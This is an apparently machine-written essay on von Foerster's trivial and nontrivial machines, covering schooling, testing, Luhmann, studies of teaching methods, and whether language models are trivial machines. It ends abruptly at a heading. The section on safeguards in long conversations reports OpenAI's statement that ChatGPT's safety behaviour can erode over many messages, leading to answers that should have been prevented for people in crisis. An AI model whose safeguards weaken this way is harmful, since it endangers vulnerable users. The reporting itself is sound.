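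Von Foerster's complaint about fixed rules does not fit his own nontrivial machines, whose rules stay the same while their states change. Forecasters of such a machine go wrong when they mistake the behaviour they have seen so far for the whole rule. His criticism applies to futurists who simply extend a curve, but not to forecasters who take account of a society's current state.

In the Washington keynote, von Foerster also complained that mass media talk to people who cannot talk back. He attributed much of the apathy and distrust in society to this missing feedback, and wanted cyberneticians to supply a "universally accessible social input device". This problem differs from trivialization, in which a school fixes how people respond to it, because here the broadcaster does not respond to people. Anyone with a phone can now publish to the world, yet apathy and distrust persist.

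In a later talk, "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", he warned that people who do not set their own purposes will have others set them, and will then excuse themselves by saying that they only obeyed orders. Such people present themselves as trivial machines, with an order as the input and an act as the output. In *Lethology* he extended his idea that tests test tests to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which judges question a hidden party and try to tell whether it is a person or a computer. Von Foerster said that if the judges take the computer for a person, they have failed the test and the machine hasn't passed it. He also discussed questions such as "is X a criminal?" and "is X insane?", and held the jurors, judges and psychiatrists who answer them responsible for their answers. They are still bound by the facts, however, and a jury that convicts a man who was abroad on the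 day of the crime has made a mistake.

### Followers in education and beyond

Bula (2015), a philosopher at the Universidad de la Salle in Bogotá, turned the idea into guidelines for schools in *Towards a non-trivializing education*. The paper starts from the premise that society's main problems are "second-order deficiencies", which people cannot solve by doing the same things better or more intensely. They have to do something different. On this view, an education that only reproduces the present society won't help. The guidelines build on nontrivial machines, legitimate questions and Ashby's law of requisite variety.

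The law applies to anyone who has to keep things steady against disturbances. Suppose there are *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible responses, and that no response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *D*/*R*. Someone with two remedies for ten kinds of trouble will get at least five different results, however well she chooses.

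This is a reason to teach people many responses, but a person with many responses can still be trivial. A doctor who knows the standard treatment for each of a thousand diseases has great variety, yet a colleague can predict every prescription she writes. The law supports Bula's argument better for problems that nobody has met before. A fixed list has no entry for them, so people have to learn new responses, and anyone who can do that is nontrivial by definition.

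In *A Cybernetic Musing*, Glanville described Friedrich Froebel (1782–1852), the founder of the kindergarten, as a cybernetician before cybernetics. He admitted that people in his field often make such claims to give it legitimacy, but thought this one better founded than most. Froebel compared children to plants growing in a garden. This view of teaching is far from the Nuremberg funnel, because a gardener can only help a plant to grow. However, the comparison supports only half of von Foerster's case, because a gardener who plants a bean can predict what will come up.

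Von Foerster took his ideas to managers and family therapists. In an address to therapists in Paris, published in 1991, he contrasted "Thou shalt", which an outsider to a situation says when telling others how to act, with "I shall", which a participant says. On this view, a therapist who treats a family as a machine to be repaired has forgotten that she is now part of it.

### Where the argument needs evidence

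Von Foerster ran several claims together, and they need different kinds of support:

1. Pupils are nontrivial machines.
2. No test can work out a nontrivial mind.
3. Tests can therefore measure only how far a school has made its pupils conform.
4. Schools remove internal states that their pupils would otherwise have kept.

Pupils can safely be called nontrivial, because anyone who can learn responds differently afterwards. Von Foerster reported that all his friends considered themselves nontrivial but were less sure about other people.

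Von Foerster was also right that no test can work out a whole mind, because nobody can put a useful limit on the number of its states. But a teacher rarely needs that much. *Lethology* retells the neurologist Oliver Sacks's story of twins in a state hospital whom doctors had diagnosed as autistic, psychotic or severely retarded. Sacks heard them exchanging six-figure numbers with obvious pleasure, wrote the numbers down, and found that all of them were prime. The next day he offered the twins an eight-figure number that he knew from a book was prime, and after half a minute or more they both smiled. Von Foerster concluded that the twins' minds were an enigma, as ours are. Others have since questioned Sacks's account. If it is accurate, a simple test with a number he already knew was prime showed him what the twins were doing, though not how they did it.

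Tests can therefore measure more than conformity. A child may have learned "6" by heart, but there are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and hardly anyone memorizes them all. A pupil who gets ten of these right, chosen at random, almost certainly has a method. A teacher can check this because the answers are fixed.

The claim that schools remove internal states is causal and needs evidence. In Boulder von Foerster offered one experiment, in which the psychologist George Miller had people sort 36 printed words by similarity of meaning. Twenty adults put nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs. Children in the third and fourth grades put together words used in talking about the same thing, such as "eat" and "apple". Von Foerster saw in the children's groups a richness that education had destroyed. But Miller compared age groups, so the difference may come from growing up,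 and the children had already spent several years at school. The children were also no less predictable than the adults, since all twenty of them put "eat" with "apple".

Von Foerster also knew that people can learn from being tested. His theory of memory did not fit the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's data on forgetting until von Foerster accounted for how each test helped people relearn part of the list.

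Von Foerster's story of the six-year-old is evidence against his use of the word "amputate". The boy proved his answer that afternoon, so the punishment had not removed whatever had produced it, though it may well have taught him to keep such answers to himself at school. To find out whether years of such treatment do remove something, researchers would have to follow similar pupils through different kinds of teaching and testing, then give them problems they had not been drilled on. Von Foerster cited no study of that kind.

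## The case for fixed answers, tests and predictable institutions

Much independent thinking starts from settled answers. A child working on Goldbach's conjecture has to know that 7 + 11 makes 18 and that 15 is not prime. If her sums came out differently every time, she would learn nothing about even numbers. People who defend fixed answers in school usually want open questions too, and they think pupils reach them sooner when they already know some things without having to think about them.

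Von Foerster's own equations support this defence. A nontrivial machine is built from fixed tables, so its varied behaviour depends partly on dependable responses, just as a pianist's improvisation depends on her fingers playing a scale the same way every time.

In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, the psychologists Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) based their case for guided teaching on the structure of human memory and the differences between experts and novices. A person can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner who has to search for a method uses that capacity on the search, and she may reach the answer without remembering how she got there. An expert has room to search because most of what she needs is already in her long-term memory.

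These arguments justify fixed answers only as a means to other ends, so a school that drilled its pupils for ten years and never asked them an open question would still deserve von Foerster's criticism.

### Tests as samples

An examiner can estimate what a pupil knows from a sample of her answers, without knowing how her mind works. Suppose a spelling course covers 5,000 words, and a pupil correctly spells 40 of 50 drawn at random. She can probably spell between 70 and 90 per cent of the whole list. Similarly, an observer can test his predictions about a hidden machine on random inputs and learn roughly how often they fail.

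The estimate depends on the 50 words being representative of the other 4,950. If the teacher had seen the 50 beforehand and drilled only those, the same 40 correct spellings would give almost no information about the rest.

An examiner who asks when Napoleon was born wants to find out whether the pupil knows the year. Von Foerster objected that the examiner already knows the answer to his question, but the examiner does not know in advance whether the pupil does, so his real question is legitimate by von Foerster's definition. A sensible marking scheme also accepts every true form of the answer.

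A test can also protect pupils from being misjudged. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large American school district that had chosen children for its gifted classes mainly on the recommendation of parents and teachers. When the district began to test every second-grader, without lowering its standards, many more poor, black and Hispanic children qualified. A test with fixed answers had identified abilities that teachers who saw these children every day had missed, so tests are not only instruments of conformity.

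### Officials who behave like machines

In 1918 the sociologist Max Weber compared the modern judge to a vending machine. People put in the files and the fees at the top, and the judgment comes out at the bottom, with more or less sound reasons attached. Weber was explaining that capitalist firms plan by calculation, so they need courts and offices whose conduct they can calculate, much as an engineer calculates the output of a machine. A judge who decided each case by his own sense of fairness might be wiser, but his rulings would be too unpredictable to plan around.

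In von Foerster's terms, Weber's judge is a trivial machine, and the people who come before him have good reason to want him to be one. A widow who claims a pension needs the official to give the same decision on the same facts, whatever his mood and whoever her relatives are. Predictable officials matter most to people without influence, since well-connected people can often get what they want from unpredictable ones.

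The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the case for predictable law a moral basis in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king, Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex makes no general rules, keeps them secret, or applies them to what people did before he made them. His rules are unintelligible, contradict each other, or demand the impossible. He changes them too often, and his officials don't enforce them as he announced them. In every case his subjects can't tell how to act. Fuller held that governing people by rules means treating them as responsible agents who can understand a rule and decide what to do in light of it.

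On this view, fixed behaviour in one place allows free behaviour in another. Someone who can rely on the law of contract can sign a thirty-year lease and open whatever kind of shop she likes. A stable law gives the people living under it more choices, as von Foerster's own rule demands.

An official who applies published rules is predictable to the people he deals with, while one who does whatever his superior tells him is predictable only to that superior. To everyone else, he may be as erratic as the superior himself. Fuller could condemn such an official as readily as von Foerster condemned people who only obey orders.

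This defence has limits. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Fuller that a government could meet all eight requirements and still be very wicked, since a cruel rule can be public, clear and stable. Weber himself warned in the same essay that bureaucracy, together with the machine, was building the housing for a future serfdom, to which people might one day have to submit as helplessly as the peasants of ancient Egypt. Triviality also does not suit every official, since a judge facing a case that no lawmaker foresaw has to find an answer that nobody had listed.

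### Luhmann and Schorr on what teachers cannot do

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom von Foerster honoured with his 1993 lecture, accepted von Foerster's description of pupils but drew a less indignant conclusion. In *Das Kind als Medium der Erziehung* ("The Child as the Medium of Education"), Luhmann (1991) argued that thoughts lead to further thoughts in a mind, while communications lead to further communications in a lesson, and that neither can carry out the other's operations. Through language, a teacher can disturb a pupil's mind, but the pupil's own state determines what happens next. "A pupil who grins, grins," he wrote, and one who calculates, calculates. The teacher can praise or scold, but cannot specify the thoughts that will follow.

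Luhmann added that pupils are not trivial machines and that a teacher sees them only from the outside. If she tries to control what happens, she also has to keep reacting to what the pupils do, so they control her as well. Strictly speaking, then, educators cannot do what they set out to do, and he wanted to know how teaching continues anyway.

Luhmann's answer is that educators work with a simplification they call "the child". They treat the child as a medium, a loose material that can take on firmer forms, as soil takes a footprint. The forms are items of knowledge, which teachers think of as something a pupil has and can recall correctly when needed. Luhmann pointed out that this amounts to wanting children to be trivial machines, "which they are not and cannot become". He attributed this wish to society's demand for reliability, since only trivial machines are reliable. Morgner (2024),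 in *The Medium in the Sociology of Niklas Luhmann*, uses this idea of the child to answer critics who think Luhmann's sociology ignores human beings.

If children cannot become trivial machines, schools can only be guilty of trying to make them so. Luhmann did think the attempt has drawbacks. Whatever a school teaches obscures other things its students could learn, and schools treat forgetting as a misfortune, although a mind that never forgot anything would work badly.

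He kept grades apart from teaching. Scientists sort claims into true and false, but he thought education has no comparable pair of values of its own. Good and bad marks, passes and fails, come from *selection*, which means deciding who goes on to what, and he noticed that teachers tend to see grading as forced on them. A mark therefore doesn't have to describe a pupil's mind. When selecting pupils, a school has to treat those who gave the same answers alike, whatever they were thinking, and a pupil can reasonably demand this.

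Luhmann also thought the choice of what to teach should depend on what further learning it makes possible. A child who learns to walk, speak or read gains possibilities of learning that nobody has yet determined. He saw professional training as preparing someone to notice things quickly and give up preconceived opinions, rather than fixing how she will act in a given situation. By this standard, the alphabet is a much better fixed answer to teach than the dates of minor kings.

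Luhmann and the educationist Karl Eberhard Schorr had already described the underlying difficulty in 1979 as education's "technology deficit". By a technology they meant a set of rules that lead reliably from a measure to its effect, as a recipe does in a bakery. Bednarz (2018) notes that they saw causality as the central problem of pedagogy. A teacher needs to believe that her actions bring about learning, but she has no rule that will bring it about in a particular pupil. Arnold and Nittel credit the thesis with a lasting influence on German pedagogy and want educators to criticize it more confidently. In *Strukturelle Bedingungen von Reformpädagogik*, Luhmann and Schorr (1988) argued that school reforms are structural necessities of the education system, and not just recurring bursts of dissatisfied idealism. That is easy to believe if no method works reliably, because every method will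 then produce failures that reformers can point to. On this view, von Foerster's call for different questions would be one more such reform.

Luhmann (2026), *Erziehung*, a manuscript on education published long after his death, argues that people become members of a society by learning what others expect of them. But anyone who knows what others expect also knows how to do the opposite, so no society can produce conformity without also making deviance possible. Luhmann therefore rejected conformity as a measure of whether socialization has succeeded. A pupil who has learned which answer the teacher wants has also learned which answer will make the class laugh. If this is right, trivializing a child by training her to give prescribed answers also gives her at least one option she did not have before.

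### Explaining or letting pupils discover

Von Foerster's remedy was a school that asks open questions. The closest comparable approach that researchers have studied extensively is teaching by discovery. The largest clear comparison, *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011), pooled two sets of experiments. The first compared learners who had to discover the material for themselves, without guidance or feedback, with learners who were taught explicitly. The second compared learners who had help discovering the material with learners taught in various other ways.

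Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By this measure, explicit teaching beat unassisted discovery by 0.38 across 108 studies (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.50). Assisted discovery beat the other methods by 0.30 across 56 studies (interval 0.15 to 0.44).

| Method | Compared with | Advantage (*d*) |
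|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | unassisted discovery | 0.63 |
| Feedback | unassisted discovery | 0.46 |
| Direct teaching | unassisted discovery | 0.29 |
| Ready-made explanations | unassisted discovery | 0.28 |
| Guided discovery | other methods | 0.50 |
| Learners explain the material themselves | other methods | 0.36 |
| Learners generate their own rules or answers | other methods | −0.15 |

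Both sides of the argument can use these figures. *Yes, actually*, a post on the blog Mathematical Musings, notes with surprise that people cite the paper in support of explicit instruction, although the paper's answer to the question in its title is yes. The results count against the idea that children learn best when adults stop telling them things. They also support asking pupils to explain their thinking, which is close to what von Foerster wanted, because a teacher who asks a child how she got her answer usually doesn't know what she will say. Asking for explanations did better than most other methods, but not clearly better than showing pupils worked examples. Assisted discovery as a whole had an advantage of only 0.06 over worked examples, which could easily be chance.

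The averages deserve some caution. Results of single experiments ranged from 2.4 standard deviations in favour of explicit teaching to 4.6 in favour of unassisted discovery, and the experiments at both extremes had only a dozen or so learners in each group. Explicit teaching had an advantage of 0.67 in studies from leading journals, 0.24 in those from lesser journals, and practically none in unpublished ones. Alfieri and colleagues had predicted that young children would suffer most from unassisted discovery, but adolescents did.

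Direct Instruction, which Siegfried Engelmann and others developed in Illinois in the 1960s, is the most scripted form of explicit teaching. Its programmes tell teachers what to say and in what order, and pupils move on only when they have mastered a step. Its designers assume that pupils are logical beings who infer rules from examples, even though a critic looking for trivialization in a classroom would probably start with these programmes. They also assume that a pupil who gets something wrong has usually drawn a reasonable conclusion from ambiguous examples. If every triangle on the board is red, a child may decide that "triangle" means a red shape, so the designers choose examples that rule out the wrong conclusions. The pupil is like someone working out a hidden machine, and the designer chooses her examples the way a good experimenter chooses his own inputs, to exclude rival tables.

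Stockard, Wood and colleagues (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Direct Instruction Curricula*, pooled 328 studies with almost 4,000 effects, published over half a century. All their estimates favoured the programmes. They call the effects moderate to large by the usual benchmarks, on which 0.5 is medium and 0.8 large, and the effects hardly faded after the teaching ended. The estimates for attitudes, self-esteem and behaviour were also positive but were not significant in the fuller statistical models, so there is no sign that scripted lessons harmed children in these respects and no firm evidence that they helped.

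The meta-analysis drew on a bibliography from the National Institute for Direct Instruction, which supports schools using the programmes, and included many designs weaker than randomized trials. Stockard (2023) deposited the data in *A Meta-Analysis of 50 Years of Research on the Direct Instruction*, so others can check the work. An earlier meta-analysis of whole-school reforms had put the effect of Direct Instruction at only 0.15.

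These results do not really refute the technology deficit. If we pick one learner at random from each side of a comparison where explicit teaching has an advantage of 0.38, the one who had the explanation will do better about 61 times in 100. That advantage is worth having in a school system with millions of pupils, but Luhmann and Schorr were right that a teacher cannot count on an effect in a particular child. She can still have reason to prefer one method to another.

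In 2022 Lin Zhang, Paul Kirschner, William Cobern and John Sweller reopened the dispute over which kind of evidence to trust. They argued that American policy on science teaching favoured inquiry, in which pupils investigate questions themselves, because it relied on studies of whole programmes. A programme changes many things at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped. They thought controlled experiments, which change one thing at a time, gave inquiry little support. Ton de Jong and a dozen co-authors replied in 2023 that this was a selective reading. They held that inquiry often gives pupils a better understanding of concepts, and that teachers should combine it with direct instruction according to the topic and what the pupils already know. Sweller and others responded in 2024, still favouring explicit teaching for novices.

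The two camps disagree less about practice than their titles suggest, since hardly anyone in either defends leaving beginners alone. Their remaining dispute is largely over whether pupils should try a problem before or after the teacher explains the method, which experimenters can test. Manu Kapur, who developed a version of trying first, calls it productive failure. A meta-analysis of 53 studies found an effect size of 0.36 in favour of trying first. After the researchers corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results, their estimate rose to 0.87. Such corrections normally shrink an effect, so the smaller figure is safer.

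This is the most favourable experimental result for von Foerster. For a while the pupils give answers that nobody has prescribed, many of them wrong, and they understand the standard method better as a result. However, explaining first worked better for children in the second to fifth grades and for general skills that don't belong to one subject. ACU's *Design and plan learning activities and/or programmes of study*, a university's guide for its own teachers, reports a similar finding from a meta-analysis of 72 studies of inquiry in science and mathematics, in which younger or less experienced learners gained most from specific guidance. Children at the age when schooling worried von Foerster most seem to be the ones who most need someone to show them what to do.

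### What tests do to pupils, and what schools do to tests

Taking a test changes what the pupil remembers. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages. Some then read the passage again, while others wrote down as much of it as they could remember, without learning whether they were right. Five minutes later the students who had reread the passage recalled 81 per cent of it, and those who had tested themselves recalled 75. A week later the figures were 42 and 56 per cent. Tests also help in classrooms, where a 2021 meta-analysis of 222 studies by Chunliang Yang and colleagues found that quizzes raised achievement by about half a standard deviation.

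Von Foerster could claim part of this result, since we would expect a test to alter a pupil who is a nontrivial machine. But the change counts against his larger charge, because the tested students remembered more. Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard pooled 122 experiments in 2018 and found that practice tests also helped learners answer new kinds of questions, not just repeat answers, with an average effect size of 0.40. The benefit was weak for parts of the material that the practice had not covered.

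Test scores can mislead when the results matter to the school. Around 1990, Daniel Koretz, an American specialist in educational measurement, and his colleagues studied a district that had replaced one standardized mathematics test with another. In the first year of the new test, third-graders scored about half a school year lower than their predecessors had on the old one. Over the next few years, scores climbed back to the earlier level. The researchers then gave some pupils the old test, which their teachers were no longer preparing them for, and the scores were again about half a school year lower. The scores changed because teachers had become familiar with a particular set of questions, not because the children had become better or worse at mathematics.

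Kentucky provided a larger example in the 1990s, when the state rewarded or penalized schools according to their results. Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the state's test with a national one that carried no consequences for schools. Fourth-graders' mathematics scores rose by about 0.6 of a standard deviation on the state test and by less than 0.2 on the national one. Teachers had concentrated on what the state was likely to ask, so scores on the state test no longer showed how well students knew the rest of the subject.

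The Kentucky results are the strongest evidence for von Foerster's slogan that tests test tests. Much of the gain in scores reflected how well schools had adapted to the examination, and the scores misled parents about what their children knew. But Koretz needed another fixed-answer test, one nobody had rehearsed, to find this out. His findings are a reason to change the questions often and attach fewer rewards to the scores. They don't support von Foerster's broader view that a test can only measure conformity, because a test that measured only conformity could not have revealed the problem with the first.

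Tests can also miss abilities that pupils have. Luhmann cites research by Terezinha Nunes Carraher and her colleagues in Brazil, who posed as customers at market stalls and asked the children selling fruit and other goods what various purchases would cost. The five children, aged nine to fifteen, got 98 per cent of these sums right. When the researchers later set them the same kinds of sums on paper, in the form schools use, they got 37 per cent right. On word problems they got 74 per cent. The children could calculate reliably, but the school's form of question didn't bring this out. The group was very small, but the gap is large and supports von Foerster's suspicion that a wrong answer in class may be due more to the question than to the child. The market questions had fixed answers too, so an examiner using fixed answers could still have found the skill.

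### The range of a child's answers

Von Foerster charged that schooling narrows what a person might say, and the large meta-analyses do not test this. Alfieri and colleagues sorted their outcomes into test scores, success during learning, speed, mental effort, and ratings by learners and their peers. Stockard and colleagues looked at school subjects, ability tests and attitudes. On nearly all of these measures, a higher score means that learners gave the expected answer more often or faster. Even the finding that pupils gain from explaining things in their own words rests mostly on how many expected answers they gave afterwards. A method could raise all these scores while leaving children with fewer ideas of their own, or with more, without the results showing it.

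Some experimenters have counted how many different things people do instead of how many answers they get right. In 2011 Elizabeth Bonawitz and her colleagues gave 85 preschool children a toy that could do several things, such as squeak, light up and play music. An adult told some of the children that she would show them how the toy worked, then demonstrated the squeak. These children played for less time, tried fewer different actions and found fewer of the toy's other functions than children who had no such lesson. In this case teaching narrowed the children's behaviour within minutes, before school could have had much effect on them.

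When the adult seemed to set off the squeak by accident, or broke off her demonstration halfway to attend to something else, the children explored about as much as those who had seen nothing. The researchers concluded that when someone who knows the toy shows children one function and stops, they infer that there is probably nothing else worth finding. This is a sensible conclusion from how the lesson ended, and a child who draws it has lost none of her internal states. A teacher who added that the toy did other things might well get a different result.

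## Whether a learning AI system is a trivial or a nontrivial machine

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can be described as either a trivial or a nontrivial machine. It takes in a text, called its *context*, and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is usually a short word or part of a word. Numbers called *weights* determine the computation, and the developer sets them by training the program on a huge body of writing. If the weights stay the same and the program always picks the likeliest token, the same context always leads to the same continuation, as y = f(x) requires. But someone chatting with the model types only the latest message, and the reply also depends on the earlier conversation, so the model is nontrivial if that message alone is treated as the input.

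Writers disagree about how to classify these systems, largely because they have different levels in mind. Paul (2024), in *Künstliche Dummheit* ("Artificial Stupidity"), counts deep neural networks as nontrivial machines in von Foerster's sense. He treats the weights as the internal states, 175 billion of them in GPT-3, and concludes that nobody can predict the output. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, describe a language model as "a gigantically long equation" that produces new outputs from its inputs. An equation of any length is a trivial machine if it never changes.

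Paul's description fits a model in training but not one in ordinary use. The weights stay the same while people use the model, and a machine whose state never changes is trivial, so the weights belong to the rule *f* and not to the state *z*. Landgrebe and Smith are right about a model with fixed weights, but a user supplies only part of the input to their equation.

| System | Input | What carries the past | Kind of machine |
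|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model that always picks the likeliest token | the whole context | nothing | trivial |
| Chat with that model | the latest message | the earlier conversation | nontrivial |
| Chat with stored memory and tools | the latest message | the conversation, notes and files | nontrivial |
| Model in training | the next batch of training text | the weights | nontrivial |

### A trivial machine with too many inputs

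Some models accept a context of a million tokens. If they have 100,000 different tokens to choose from, the number of full-length contexts is

100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

At 3,000 digits a page, this number would fill about 1,700 pages, while von Foerster's largest number would fill a fifth of a page. Most of these contexts are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each point, about 10^301,030 contexts would remain.

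A frozen language model is trivial but still very hard to predict from outside, because it has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. The push-button lamp, by contrast, is nontrivial but easy to predict. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article on information systems, similarly argues that such a system has so many parameters and data sources that it is nearly impossible to foresee every way it may connect an input to an output. This difficulty can arise even without a hidden state.

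The rule is much shorter than the table it generates. At two bytes each, 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk. Anyone with the weights can compute any entry in the table, though usually only by running the model on that entry's context.

### The conversation as an internal state

A chat program typically keeps a transcript and sends all of it to the model each time, with the new message at the end. In von Foerster's notation, *x* is the new message and *z* is the transcript so far. The rule *f* produces the reply, and *g* adds the message and the reply to the transcript. If a user types "Shorter, please", she gets a shorter poem or a shorter letter, depending on which came before.

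This match with von Foerster's equations has a formal basis. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) presents ways for trained models that no longer adapt and interactive finite-state transducers to simulate each other. These transducers are a kind of finite-state machine, the class of machines from which von Foerster took his formalism.

Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, approach language models through Luhmann's sociology and cite von Foerster's nontrivial machines when they discuss technology that has become too complex to understand. They don't classify language models as trivial or nontrivial, but they do say that a network's output is in theory reproducible for a given input, and that a model can refer back to its own earlier text only because that text comes in again as input. For them, the opaque part is how training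 produced the computation.

The transcript is an unusually accessible internal state, since users can read, copy or edit it, and can reset the machine by opening a new chat. They can't always see all of it, because providers often put their own instructions before the conversation, and some don't show the reasoning that a model writes before it replies. If a conversation outgrows the context, the program has to drop or summarize the oldest part. Two conversations that differ only in what the program dropped will then get the same reply, just as the lamp responds the same way after three presses and after 301.

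A model also works in a closed loop while it writes, since each token it chooses becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose it always picks the most likely token, receives nothing from outside, and drops its oldest token when the context is full. Because the number of possible contexts is finite, it must eventually repeat itself, just as von Foerster's four-letter machine ended in CADAD. This could take up to 10^5,000,000 steps, but real models can start repeating much sooner. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) showed that models which aim for the most probable text tend to get stuck on a phrase.

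### How much the conversation changes the answer

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of splitting an instruction to a model across several messages. They split 600 instructions for six tasks, such as writing code, querying a database and solving school mathematics problems. One problem asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. (He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours.) In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting, one at a time.

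Another language model played the user. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: whole, in pieces but all in one message, and one piece per message. This produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one at a time, with an average drop of 39 per cent, even though the models could try again after each message and needed only one correct attempt to succeed. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95 per cent of their performance on whole instructions, so splitting the instructions did little harm by itself.

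The researchers also tried repeating what the user had already said, for two models and four of the tasks. The scores are out of 100.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| In pieces, in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, with everything repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
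| One piece per message, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

In the last two rows, the final message contains everything the model needs, yet the model does much worse than when it gets the same information in a fresh conversation. By then the transcript also contains the model's own earlier replies. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details, and then rely on their own wrong answers. So a large part of the state that lowers performance comes from the model's own output.

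A conversation's history does not always make the models perform worse. When each message added two sentences to a document they had to translate, they did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas the added fact that Jay's snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and real people seldom reveal exactly one fact per message. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that the simulation's mistakes had hurt the model in fewer than 2 per cent of them. The loss also appeared when they split instructions into only two parts. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the newest ones cope.

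Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to unreliable models, and report that their method for closing this gap significantly reduces the loss. The two explanations call for different remedies, but under both, a model's answer depends on the course of the conversation. If a model gave the same final answer whatever course the conversation took, that answer would still depend on the model's history, but only on which facts the user had supplied.

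### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August after cases in which people had turned to ChatGPT during acute crises. It wrote that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT may correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens. "Degrade" here refers to the model's behaviour, since the weights do not change during a conversation.

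The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's later claim, based on its own assessment, that an updated model was more than 95 per cent reliable even in longer and more difficult conversations.

A question that is harmless on its own may need a different answer after an hour of despairing messages, and only a system whose behaviour depends on its history can give one. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes changes meant to help the system notice risk that builds up over time. Making the system ignore earlier messages would therefore be no solution. Users need its answers to depend on the right parts of the history.

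### Random variation

Chat systems usually choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely tokens, and at temperature zero they always take the most likely one. At higher temperatures the same context can produce different replies, so the system is no longer trivial, but the difference need not come from a change in internal state. Von Foerster's definitions of trivial and nontrivial machines both assume a deterministic machine, so a system that chooses at random fits neither.

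*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal article on copyright and AI, calls a process non-deterministic if the same input can lead to different outputs, and stochastic only if probabilities also correctly describe the variation. It adds that engineers build in variation because a program that can make four different pictures from one request is more useful than a program that can make only one.

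In software, random numbers usually come from a small deterministic machine. One such machine multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, going through all sixteen numbers before it repeats. It is a nontrivial machine, and restarting it from the same number produces the same "random" choices. Real generators have many more states but work on the same principle. People who describe a language model as a fixed program that samples at random are therefore describing a trivial machine connected to a nontrivial one that supplies the random numbers.

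Replies to the same prompt can differ even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that a version of the Qwen3 model, asked a thousand times to tell the researchers about the physicist Richard Feynman, produced 80 different texts. All thousand replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

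The cause is how computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The lab added the same eight numbers, which should total zero, in ten thousand random orders and got 102 different answers. Servers handle several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen.

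From the lab's point of view the server is deterministic, because the same set of requests always gives the same results. The individual user sees variation because she can't see the other requests, which are inputs to the server and not a state left over from her own past use. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer mattered, all thousand texts came out identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second system for running models adopted the method. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also traced differences in output across hardware and software settings to rounding. Their remedy is to store the weights with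 16 binary digits but calculate with 32.

### When chance becomes history

A small random difference early in a conversation can affect everything after it. Laban and colleagues measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores across repeated runs of the same instruction. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8. When it received one piece per message, the gap was still 29.7 points with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. The researchers attribute this to cascading deviations, in which a single different token in an early reply changes the course of the rest of the conversation. Later replies are generated from a transcript that includes that token, whatever produced it.

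An observer can separate the effect of chance from that of history by running the same history many times and then changing it. Suppose a model solves a problem in 90 per cent of runs after one conversation and in 50 per cent after another. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the first case and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. The average of these, 0.17, is due to chance. The two success rates each differ from their mean of 0.7 by 0.2, so history adds 0.2² = 0.04. Someone who pooled the runs would see only the total variance, 0.21. Someone who ran each conversation once could not distinguish chance from history, and might invent hidden states to explain chance variation, as Gaines warned.

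### Memory and tools

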